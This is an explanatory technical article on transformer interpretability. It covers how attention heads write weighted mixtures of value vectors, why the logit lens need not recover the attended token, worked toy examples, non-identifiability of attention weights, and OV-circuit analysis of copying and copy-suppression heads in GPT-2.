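# Attention outputs as weighted mixtures of value vectors, and why reading the residual stream through the unembedding does not recover the attended token

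## What attention adds to a token's state, and what the logit lens reads

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed list, called its vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one half to encode the source sentence and another to produce the target sentence. Most later language models, including the GPT series, keep only the second half and are called decoder-only transformers.

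A language model computes long lists of numbers between reading text and producing probabilities, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations) try to work out what those numbers represent. Two of their tools are easy to run. A plot of attention weights shows how strongly the model draws on each earlier token at a given point, and the logit lens turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. When part of the model has just attended to "France", the logit lens often doesn't rank "France" first for the updated state, even if the model is working properly. This follows from what attention adds to a state and what the lens computes from it.

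### From a token to a prediction

The tokenizer of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token's starting vector in the embedding matrix, W_E. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 numbers. Some models then add a vector for the token's position, as Vaswani and colleagues did, while others add position information later, when they compute attention.

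That gives five vectors. Each is the starting value of a residual stream, which is the vector kept at a token position, to which every layer adds its output. People also call these vectors "embeddings" at every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer "residual stream", partly because they think part of the vector at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens.

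Each layer of the model then has two parts. An attention layer moves information between positions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down. The usual words for what these parts do are "read" and "write", and they mean very little. To read is to multiply the stream by a matrix. To write is to add a vector to it. With x_i^0 for the embedding at position i, the state after ℓ layers is

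x_i^ℓ = x_i^0 + (the attention writes and MLP writes of layers 1 to ℓ at position i)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this sum central to the field because it lets an analyst separate a state into the contributions of single components. Since each layer only adds to the state, it cannot overwrite what an earlier layer wrote, but it can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons do this.

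After the last layer comes the final normalization. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and other models use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. (Modern models also normalize the input to every attention and MLP layer. Most written formulas leave this out, and so do the ones here.) Then the unembedding W_U turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. Its row for token t is u_t, and the score is a dot product:

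logit_t = u_t · norm(x_i^L)

where L is the number of layers. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates all the logits and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities. At the position of "is", a competent model gives "Paris" a high one.

Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming from the name "unembedding" that W_U undoes W_E. Their argument uses a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the product W_U W_E. Because its only input is the current token, the best this model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, so "Barack" gives "Obama" and not "Barack". The same product remains in deeper models as part of the direct path, the route by which a vector reaches the unembedding without passing through any later layer. Models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, such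 as GPT-2, are a partial exception, because unembedding the token's embedding before any layer has run gives roughly the input token.

### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the same streams. The original transformer had eight per layer. For any one update, the destination position is the one whose state the head updates, and the source positions are the ones it reads from. In a decoder-only model a mask shuts out everything to the right of the destination, so a head working at "is" has five sources, "is" itself included. Elhage and colleagues lay out the computation in three steps:

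1. For each source position j, multiply its state by a matrix W_V. The result is the value vector, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. Multiply each value vector by its attention weight A_ij and add them up: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. Multiply the sum by the output matrix W_O and add the result, W_O r_i, to the destination's residual stream. This vector is the head's write.

An attention weight is a source position's share in the mixture. The weights for one destination lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Softmax gives every visible position a weight above zero, so each contributes at least slightly. If a head at "is" gives "France" a weight of 0.7, the other four tokens share the remaining 0.3, and the result is a single vector with no record of which part came from which token. Vaswani and colleagues described this averaging as reducing "effective resolution" and used several heads per layer to counteract it.

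The weights come from two other matrices. The head multiplies the destination's state by W_Q to get a query, and each source's state by W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is that source's score, and a softmax over the scores gives the weights. The queries and keys affect only how much of each value vector goes into the mixture, since W_V and W_O determine the content.

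Elhage and colleagues call where a head attends and what it moves from there "completely separable", and this separation causes a characteristic error that they often saw in their one-layer models. Suppose a single head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases, the head attends from the preposition back to "keep". The information it moves depends only on "keep", so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

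A head's attention weights and values are separable but connected, because queries, keys and values are all computed from residual streams. An earlier head's output can therefore change a later head's weights, its values, or both. The two are independent once the weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which they record every head's attention weights on one run and hold them constant on a second. In a model without MLP layers, and with normalization set aside, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

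"Attended token" is therefore a looser term than it sounds. It refers to the input token at the source position with the largest attention weight, but the head multiplies W_V by the state at that position, and beyond the first layer that state already contains the writes of earlier layers. By the middle of a model, the stream at "France" may also hold a good deal about "capital of". The value vector keeps only part of this state. In the original transformer, a state had 512 dimensions and a value vector had 64, so a head could carry at most 64 independent directions. Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio of head dimension to state dimension between a tenth and a hundredth. W_O can then map what remains to directions that have little to do with u_France.

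Current models differ in how they produce keys and values. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 derives its keys and values from a compressed vector. Attention in both models still outputs a weighted sum of value vectors.

### What the logit lens computes

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post under a pseudonym, proposed the logit lens. The idea is simple. The final state goes through the last normalization and the unembedding to give a prediction, and the states in the middle of the model have the same width, so one can put them through the same two operations and look at what comes out. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the formal version. They write the model's logits as a function of the state at layer ℓ plus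 all later writes, then set the later writes to zero:

lens(x_i^ℓ) = W_U norm(x_i^ℓ)

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the logit lens output at a given layer as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

Published descriptions of the logit lens differ on normalization. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their formula, and nostalgebraist's plots used LayerNorm without its learned scale and offset. These choices can change which token ranks first, so two "logit lens" programs may give different results for the same state. Only the version with the complete final normalization is sure to reproduce the model's output when applied to the last layer.

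In the logit lens post, nostalgebraist wrote that other work on transformer internals had mostly studied what the model attends to. The lens was meant to show what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, but not how it got there within the step. In GPT-2, the readings moved toward the final output over the layers. Nostalgebraist also warned that a state probably holds other information that a list of tokens cannot show.

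One reason for that warning is that the lens depends on all layers sharing the same coordinates. A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and allow for the rotation in the next. Its output would be unchanged, but its intermediate states would look like gibberish through W_U. nostalgebraist raised this case and suggested that the additive structure of transformers, together with common training methods, discourages it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, treat the shared coordinates as an assumption that needs correcting, especially in earlier layers.

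Even with matching coordinates, a single head contributes only a small part of what the logit lens reads. Halfway up the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2, the state is the sum of an embedding, the outputs of 24 MLPs and the outputs of every head in 24 attention layers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream. They also found that in models with wide streams, the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A head can therefore write something that later layers use heavily but that barely changes the logits read directly from the state.

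### The state at position i predicts token i + 1

Training compares the output at position i with the token at position i + 1 and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. In the example, this pushes the final state above "France" toward whatever follows "France" in the training text, such as "is" or a comma, and the final state above "is" toward "Paris". The objective does not directly reward a state for decoding to the token at its own position or to a token that some head attended to. nostalgebraist described the result as a deadline. A vector that starts as token i has to become a prediction of token i + 1 by the last layer, and the longer it resembles token i, the fewer layers remain to convert it.

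A token's state also supplies information to later positions. At "is", the model needs to use the fact that the country was France, and heads there can fetch it from the stream at "France". Training rewards this too, through the loss at the later position. These heads read the stream through W_V, not W_U, so the information can be stored in any form that W_V picks up, whether or not it resembles a vocabulary token. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on downstream may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place to later writes.

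The logit lens sometimes recovers the attended token. Some heads copy, meaning they raise the logit of the token they attend to, and a large enough write of this kind dominates the reading. Whether a head copies depends on its W_V and W_O, and can't be determined from its attention weights.

### Three questions about one head and one state

| Question | What answers it | What the answer depends on |
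|---|---|---|
| Where did the head read? | Its attention weights | Queries and keys |
| What did it write? | The vector W_O r_i | Attention weights, source states, W_V and W_O |
| What would the model predict from the state? | The logit lens | Every write up to that layer, final normalization and W_U |

These are easy to confuse because each can produce the name of a token. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and write a vector that raises the logits of several European cities, while the lens on the updated state still gives "the" because other writes outweigh the head's. All three findings would be correct. The lens result wouldn't show that the head had ignored "France", nor would the attention weights show that the updated state represents "France" in a form the unembedding can read.

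The procedures that follow answer the three questions separately. Running the model gives the attention weights directly. What a head wrote can be computed from its matrices and the source states. Ablation tests whether the write mattered by removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and seeing what changes. The logit lens, and later readouts that try to correct it, address the prediction question.

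## Working out one head's output and its reading by hand

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit lens takes the dot product of the result with each token's unembedding vector. If we know the attention weights, we can therefore calculate how much each source position contributes to each token's score. With three-dimensional vectors, the calculation can be done by hand and still shows several ways the lens's top token can differ from the attended token.

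### The lens logit as a sum

Let x_i be the state at destination i just before an attention layer. Each head in the layer adds its write, and the MLP has not yet run. If one writes out the value vectors, the state after the attention layer is

x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the source positions that i can see. Leave normalization aside for now. The lens takes the dot product of this state with u_t, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

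lens_t = u_t · x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (u_t · W_O^h W_V^h x_j)

The first term is the score that token t had before the layer ran. Every other term belongs to one head and one source position, and is the attention weight multiplied by u_t · W_O W_V x_j. The attention weight is the same for every token in the vocabulary, but the second factor depends on t. This factor, written c_j(t) in the rest of this section, is the amount source j would add to token t's logit if the head put its whole weight on j.

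*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) scores heads by this product. It gives the example of two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a long prompt when the correct answer is the name "Yuki". The first head has a weight of 0.30 there, so it would stand out in a plot of attention weights, but it contributes about zero to the logit of "Yuki". The second has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

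This kind of accounting is usually called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies it to groups of source tokens, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) expands the logit over all layers, heads and source positions. The full expansion works because the writes of earlier heads inside x_i split by source in the same way, although the MLP terms have no source index.

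Software for real models usually stores one output matrix for the whole layer and multiplies it by the heads' results stacked end to end. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each block by its head's result, and adding the products gives the same vector. A head's W_O is therefore its block of the stored matrix.

The second detail is the bias b_V, a constant vector that some models add to each value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, count it as part of what each source supplies. But the attention weights sum to 1, so the bias adds the same W_O b_V to the head's output wherever the head attends, and it is cleaner to list it separately than to credit it to a source.

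### A copying head whose top token is not in the prompt

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a residual stream of three numbers. The unembedding rows are

u_A = (1, 0, 0)
u_B = (0, 1, 0)
u_C = (0, 0, 1)
u_D = (0, 0.707, 0.707)

All four have length 1 (0.707 is 1/√2, rounded). The prompt contains A, B and C, whose states are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). D is in the vocabulary but not in the prompt. One head reads the three positions. Its OV circuit doubles whatever state it reads, which makes it a pure copying head, so it writes (2, 0, 0) for A, (0, 2, 0) for B and (0, 0, 2) for C. We assume that the residual stream at the destination starts at zero, unlike any real stream, so that it contains only the head's output.

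Suppose the head's weights are 0.4 on A and 0.3 each on B and C. Its write is

0.4 (2, 0, 0) + 0.3 (0, 2, 0) + 0.3 (0, 0, 2) = (0.8, 0.6, 0.6)

and the scores are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.707 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.849 for D. The attended token is A and the top token is D.

Sources B and C each add 0.424 to D's score, and source A adds nothing because the first coordinate of u_D is zero. Neither B nor C contributes enough to raise its own token above A, but u_D lies halfway between u_B and u_C, so D's score includes contributions from both. D's probability is 28 percent and A's is 27, but a plot of only the top token would not show how small this gap is.

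Real vocabularies can easily contain tokens like D. The largest GPT-2 has about thirty times as many unembedding rows as dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and a mixture of several value vectors may well point closer to the row of a token outside the mixture than to the row of any token in it.

### When the top token is the attended token

For the attended token a, at source s, to come out on top, it has to beat every other token t. Write p for everything in the state apart from this head's write, including the writes of other heads. Then a beats t if

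(u_a · p − u_t · p) + A_is [c_s(a) − c_s(t)] + Σ_{j≠s} A_ij [c_j(a) − c_j(t)] > 0

The first bracket is a's lead or deficit in the rest of the stream. The second is the lead a gains from its own position, s, and the final sum covers the other positions the head reads. The whole expression is positive if the head puts nearly all its weight on s, the state at s still carries its token, the OV circuit copies that token, and the rest of the stream does not favour another token too strongly. The first condition shrinks the final sum, and the second and third together make the second bracket large. These four conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

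In the example, if A gets weight w and the other two sources share the remainder equally, A scores 2w and D scores 1.414 × (1 − w), so A scores highest once w exceeds 0.414. The first set of weights gave A slightly less than that. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the write is (1.4, 0.3, 0.3), and A scores 1.4, well above D in second place at 0.424.

If the weights stay the same but the stream at the destination holds (0, 0, 1.5) before the head runs, the state becomes (1.4, 0.3, 1.8). C now scores highest at 1.8, followed by D at 1.485 and A at 1.4, even though the head's output is unchanged. A would need a weight above 0.833 to score highest again, and with a prior state of (0, 0, 2), no weight would be enough.

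Real models are usually closer to this case than to the empty stream. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with three to four billion parameters label a sentence after seeing a few labelled examples. They measured contributions to the logits in nats, where a lead of one nat makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer that leads by 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, has 1,152 heads. When several heads attend to different tokens, the lens's top token can match at most one of those tokens.

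We again remove the prior state, and we change the OV circuit so that the head writes B's vector when it reads A, C's when it reads B, and A's when it reads C. With the same attention weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the write is (0.3, 1.4, 0.3). B now scores highest at 1.4 and A scores only 0.3, although the attention plot is identical to the copying head's.

An unchanged copying head can produce much the same result. If earlier layers have replaced the state at A's position with (0, 1, 0), the head copies that state and writes (0, 1.7, 0.3), so B scores highest, at 1.7. Since c_s(a) contains the OV matrices and the source state only as a product, an analyst cannot tell from a low value which of the two is responsible.

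The last case reverses the sign of the copying head, so that it writes (−2, 0, 0) for A and likewise for the others. The state is then (−1.4, −0.3, −0.3). A now comes last of the four tokens, at −1.4, because the head attended to it most.

| Change | State | A | B | C | D | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.849 | D |
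| Weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 (also in all rows below) | (1.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.424 | A |
| Prior state (0, 0, 1.5) | (1.4, 0.3, 1.8) | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.485 | C |
| Head writes B for A, C for B, A for C | (0.3, 1.4, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.202 | B |
| Copying head, A's state now (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1.7, 0.3) | 0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.414 | B |
| Copying head, sign reversed | (−1.4, −0.3, −0.3) | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.424 | B and C tie |

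Trained models contain heads of each kind. The second head in the Eiffel Tower illustration transforms what it reads. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads whose outputs oppose the label the model saw most recently. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that places digits in a grid, some heads attend to a digit and lower its logit.

The length of the vector written for each source also matters, because a large weight on a very short vector adds little, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out. If the copying head wrote only (0.2, 0, 0) for A, a weight of 0.7 would give A a score of 0.14, and D would again have the highest score, at 0.424.

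### Putting normalization back

Normalization happens at two points. The layer normalizes its input before the head uses it, so the x_j in c_j(t) is the normalized source state, but the head adds its output to the raw x_i. The lens then normalizes the whole updated state before applying the unembedding.

With RMSNorm, the second step divides the state x by its root mean square r and multiplies each entry by a learned scale g:

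lens_t = (1/r) (g ⊙ u_t) · x

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The scale g changes the unembedding rows once and for all, and the decomposition goes through as before with g ⊙ u_t in place of u_t. This can decide a close case. A scale of 1.1 on the first entry and 1 on the others would lift A from 0.8 to 0.88 in the first example, enough to beat D's 0.849.

The number r is the same for every token, so dividing by it changes the size of the gaps between scores but not their order. For the state (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), r is 0.673, and the scores of A and D become 1.188 and 1.260. But r depends on the entire state. If another component adds a large vector, r grows and every head's contribution to the logits shrinks, even though no head's write has changed. An exact split of the logits therefore divides every term by the r computed from the complete state. Normalizing a head's write by itself gives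 a different number, because r is then computed from that write alone.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which here changes the head's reading from D under RMSNorm to A. The mean of (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) is 0.667, and subtracting it leaves (0.133, −0.067, −0.067). Before division by the standard deviation, A scores 0.133 and D scores −0.094. The toy model exaggerates this effect because subtracting the mean removes one of three directions, compared with one of 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. Mean subtraction is linear, so one can fold it into the rows along with g. LayerNorm's learned offset then adds an amount to each token's score that doesn't depend on the state, so it counts toward the total but not toward any head's contribution.

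Elhage and colleagues summarize this by saying that layer normalization merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. Adding up contributions also works in a full-size model. Gao and Gao did this for all heads and MLPs and came within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit on each prompt.

### The same write from different attention weights

The calculation so far goes from attention weights to scores. It can't be reversed to recover the weights, even if we know the head's complete write to the residual stream and every value vector.

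We can add a fourth source to the copying head, holding the token D with the state (0, 0.5, 0.5), for which the head writes (0, 1, 1). If the sources A, B, C and D have weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the second entry of the write is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the third is the same, and the full write is (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). If the weights are instead 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, the second entry is 0.05 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the write is again (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). The most attended source is A in the first case and D in the second, but every later layer receives the same vector. The model's prediction is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the reading from any lens applied to the state.

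There are infinitely many such weightings. B and C can both have the same weight q, anywhere between 0 and 0.3, as long as D gets 0.6 − 2q. What the head writes for D is the average of what it writes for B and for C, so moving weight from D to B and C in equal shares doesn't change the output.

In the four-source example, we had to choose convenient vectors for different weights to give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that with enough sources, there are always different weights that give the same output, whatever the vectors are. Suppose the head has n source positions with weights a_1 to a_n, and each value vector v_j has d_head numbers. The proof depends on finding changes δ_1 to δ_n to the weights that leave the output the same.

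1. The changes must cancel in the mixture, Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0. This is d_head equations, one for each number in a value vector.
2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so Σ_j δ_j = 0. This is one more equation.
3. If n is greater than d_head + 1, there are more unknowns than equations. Every right-hand side is zero, so a solution exists in which the δ_j are not all zero.
4. The new weights must be positive. Softmax makes every a_j greater than zero, so multiply all the changes by a small enough positive number λ. Any λ below the smallest value of a_j / |δ_j|, taken over the sources whose δ_j is negative, will do.

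The weights a_j + λδ_j are then positive, sum to 1 and give the same mixture Σ_j a_j v_j. Multiplying by W_O gives the same write. Since λ can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many solutions. ∎

Brunner and colleagues used BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers, so the result applies when there are at least 66 source positions. In a decoder-only model, only the positions the destination can attend to count. The five tokens of "The capital of France is" are too few for the general argument, but a short prompt can still have the problem by coincidence, as the four-source example does. In the first layer of a model that keeps position information out of the value vectors, two occurrences of the same token have identical value vectors, so we cannot tell from the head's output how it divided its attention between them.

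The proof guarantees that different weights exist, but not that they change which token gets the most attention. If the weights in the example are 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each of the others, only the last 0.03 can move, so A has the largest weight in every version. But a large weight on one source doesn't always rule out a different top token. Putting 0.97 on D and 0.01 on each of the others gives the same write as putting 0.49 each on B and C and 0.01 each on A and D, because a mixture of B's and C's value vectors equals D's. Brunner and colleagues treat the limiting case, in which a single source has all the weight. A valid set of changes must then have its only negative entry at that source, so other weights exist only if a mixture of the other sources' value vectors equals that source's value vector.

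All this concerns one head's write. Recovering a prompt from complete states is a separate problem.

One possible response is to pick a standard member from each family of equivalent weightings. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, but what is left need not sum to 1 and can contain negative numbers. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a projection that keeps the sum at 1, and argue that it restores the weights as an explanation of the output. In the example, this projection maps both weightings to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The projected weights are therefore unique, but their largest entry belongs to A even when the head gave half its weight to D. They describe what the head writes to the residual stream, and someone who wants to know where it attended still needs the original weights.

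The projected weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that they never are. In the same example, weights of 0.4, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.05 project to (0.4, −0.025, 0.425, 0.2).

### Whether the head could have produced the other weights

The proof takes the value vectors as given and allows any positive weights that sum to 1. A head's weights are more constrained because the head computes them from queries and keys.

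Suppose the head's keys are single numbers, 1 for source A and 0 for B, C and D. With a query of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, the scores before softmax are 0.693, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax turns them into 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which is the first of the two equivalent weightings. No query gives the second, because B, C and D have the same key and so always receive the same weight. An analyst who knew the keys as well as the write could therefore rule out the second weighting.

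Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to the proof in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The head's scores form a table with one row per destination and one column per source. Because each score is a dot product of a query and a key, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the length of a key. The head can therefore produce a set of alternative weights only if some table within that rank limit yields them.

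They tested this on a one-layer model that classifies film reviews, with keys of 64 numbers. For each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that met all the requirements of the earlier proof. Every set required a score table of full rank, which the head could not produce.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only alternatives that they drew at random and that changed the weights of all destinations at once. Other, less random alternatives may still be achievable, and they still regard attention weights as prone to being non-unique. For a single destination, the source states fix the keys and only the query can vary, so with 64-number keys and 100 sources, the 100 scores can move in at most 64 independent directions. How many equivalent weightings remain possible then depends on the particular keys and values. An analyst with access to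 the model can avoid this question by recording the weights during the run, but someone who has only the head's write to the residual stream cannot.

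## Testing what a head writes when it attends to a token

A plot of attention weights doesn't show what a head writes. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the value and output side of attention "the opaque half", because the numbers in a value vector need not match anything a person could name. But W_V and W_O are the same for every prompt, so an analyst can compute what a head would write for each token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

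### The OV table

Suppose a head puts its whole weight on one position, and the state there is simply the embedding of token s. The write is then W_O W_V times this embedding, and the unembedding turns it into one number per vocabulary token. Doing this for every s at once gives a table with one row and one column for each token:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

The entry in row t and column s is how much the head raises the logit of t when it attends fully to s. At an attention weight of 0.3, the effect is 0.3 times as large. In the notation of the hand calculation, the entry is c_j(t) with the embedding of s as the source state.

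The copying head from that calculation makes a small example. Let the states used there serve as embeddings, with (0, 0.5, 0.5) for D. Since the head doubles whatever it reads, its table is

| Effect on the logit of | Attending to A | Attending to B | Attending to C | Attending to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

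Each token has the largest entry in its own column, so the head copies all four. The columns for B and C also show that attending to either token raises D's score by 1.414, which is why D could score highest when the head mixed them. Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so in their version of the table each attended token has a row instead of a column. Code can follow either convention, so it helps to check which one it uses before reading the table.

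Elhage and colleagues note that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a table of 2.5 billion entries. The full table doesn't have to be stored. GPT-2 Small has value vectors of 64 numbers, so each head's table is the product of a tall matrix, W_U W_O, with 64 columns and a wide matrix, W_V W_E, with 64 rows. Multiplying the tall matrix by one column of the wide matrix gives one column of the table. In models with grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share W_V, but each has its own block of W_O and therefore its own table.

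Two adjustments make the entries easier to interpret. The first is to fold the learned scales of the normalization layers into W_V and W_U, as before. The rest of normalization multiplies each column by some positive number, which preserves the order within a column but makes sizes hard to compare between columns. The second adjustment is to subtract each column's mean. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so an entry of +1 in a column that averages +2 makes its token less likely.

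### Tests for copying

Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models with attention but no MLP layers. For these models the table is exact apart from normalization, since a head can read only a token's embedding through W_V. They considered several numerical measures for automatically detecting whether a head copies.

The simplest test uses the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. In a copying head these entries should be positive, and the ones they examined tended strongly to be positive. But a positive entry doesn't show that copying is the main effect. If attending to "cat" raises the logit for "cat" by 1 and the logit for "dog" by 5, the diagonal entry is positive even though the head mostly writes "dog".

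Ranking the entries within each column deals with this case. One can measure how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or how often its own logit is among the k it raises most. Setting k above 1 allows for variants of the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, which have separate entries in the vocabulary. The result then depends on k, and ranks don't measure size, so a head that writes almost nothing can pass.

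The eigenvalues of M summarize the whole table. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens v for which Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue, so attending to that combination adds λ times the same combination to the logits. If λ is positive, tokens with the same sign in v tend to raise one another's logits. For example, if v has positive entries for plural words and negative ones for singular words, attending to a plural word tends to raise the logits of plural words in general. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues is unlikely to be an accident. Computing the eigenvalues takes little compute, because the nonzero ones are the same as those of the small matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is 64 by 64 in GPT-2 Small.

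However, all the eigenvalues can be positive while a token lowers itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

M = [ 4  3 ; −2  −1 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Attending to the first token raises that token by 4, as copying should, but attending to the second raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that such cases exist, and describe positive eigenvalues as copying "on average". The average is literal in one respect: the eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. In the four-token example both sums are 7.414. A few tokens that copy very strongly can therefore hide many that do not.

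It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, the same researchers often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the words themselves. This information helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The researchers conclude that none of the tests is a fully robust definition of copying, but they use the eigenvalues because these agree with the other measures and with inspection by eye. Judged by the eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in their 2021 one-layer model were "significantly copying".

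Large entries off the diagonal are often just as easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues describe what one-layer heads store as skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of a source token, a destination token that attends back to it from any distance, and the next token, whose logit changes. In one of their examples, Israel … K → nes, a head at "K" attends back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. This appears in the table as a large entry in the column for "Israel" and the row for "nes". As in the "keep … in mind" case, the head raises the logit of "nes" wherever it attends to "Israel", whatever the destination token.

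Some skip-trigrams are hard to classify as copying or not copying. The tokenizer in these models has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The output looks as if the model copied the name, but the diagonal of the table doesn't show this because "alph" and " Ralph" are different tokens.

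### A head that lowers the token it attends to

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, used the table to study L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero). Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict that "love" will repeat. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this behavior copy suppression.

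If a head generally lowers the token it attends to, the diagonal entries of its table should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten tokens that L10H7 lowers most. A random order would put about 0.02% of tokens there. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "to".

That result concerns an idealized source, so McDougall and colleagues also checked real text. They took pairs of positions from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, where L10H7 gave the source a weight above 10%. In 78.24% of the pairs, the source token was among the ten that the head's write from that position lowered most. The first percentage counts each vocabulary token once, while this one counts pairs as they occur in text. Still, the table predicted this head's behaviour on ordinary prompts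 rather well.

In 42% of all pairs in the real-text sample, the source token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but the head lowered another token more. In 90% of those cases, the token it lowered most was closely related to the source, such as " prison" when the head attended to " prisons". The head lowers a small group of related tokens, and a test that accepted only first place would have missed much of this.

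To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, they removed everything else about it. For each source position, they kept only the part of the head's write that lies along the source token's unembedding row and lowers that token. They also replaced the writes from most source positions with averages, and exempted only the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens gave the highest probability at the destination. The remaining question was how far this changed the model's output. They measured that with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and scored the result as

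effect explained = 1 − D(keep only copy suppression) / D(average out the head)

where each D is the average divergence from the intact model's output. The score is 76.9%. With the restriction on what the head writes but not on which sources it uses, the score is 81.1%, and with only the restriction on sources it is 95.2%.

The denominator covers only the head's direct path to the output, which carries most of its effect on the model's loss (the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability). When the effect is measured as the absolute change in loss, the same ablation preserves 45% of it. McDougall and colleagues also tried the procedure on the other heads in the last three layers, and many scored above 50%, though L10H7 scored highest. So 76.9% is good evidence that L10H7 is mostly a copy suppressor, but it should be compared with the other heads' scores rather than with zero.

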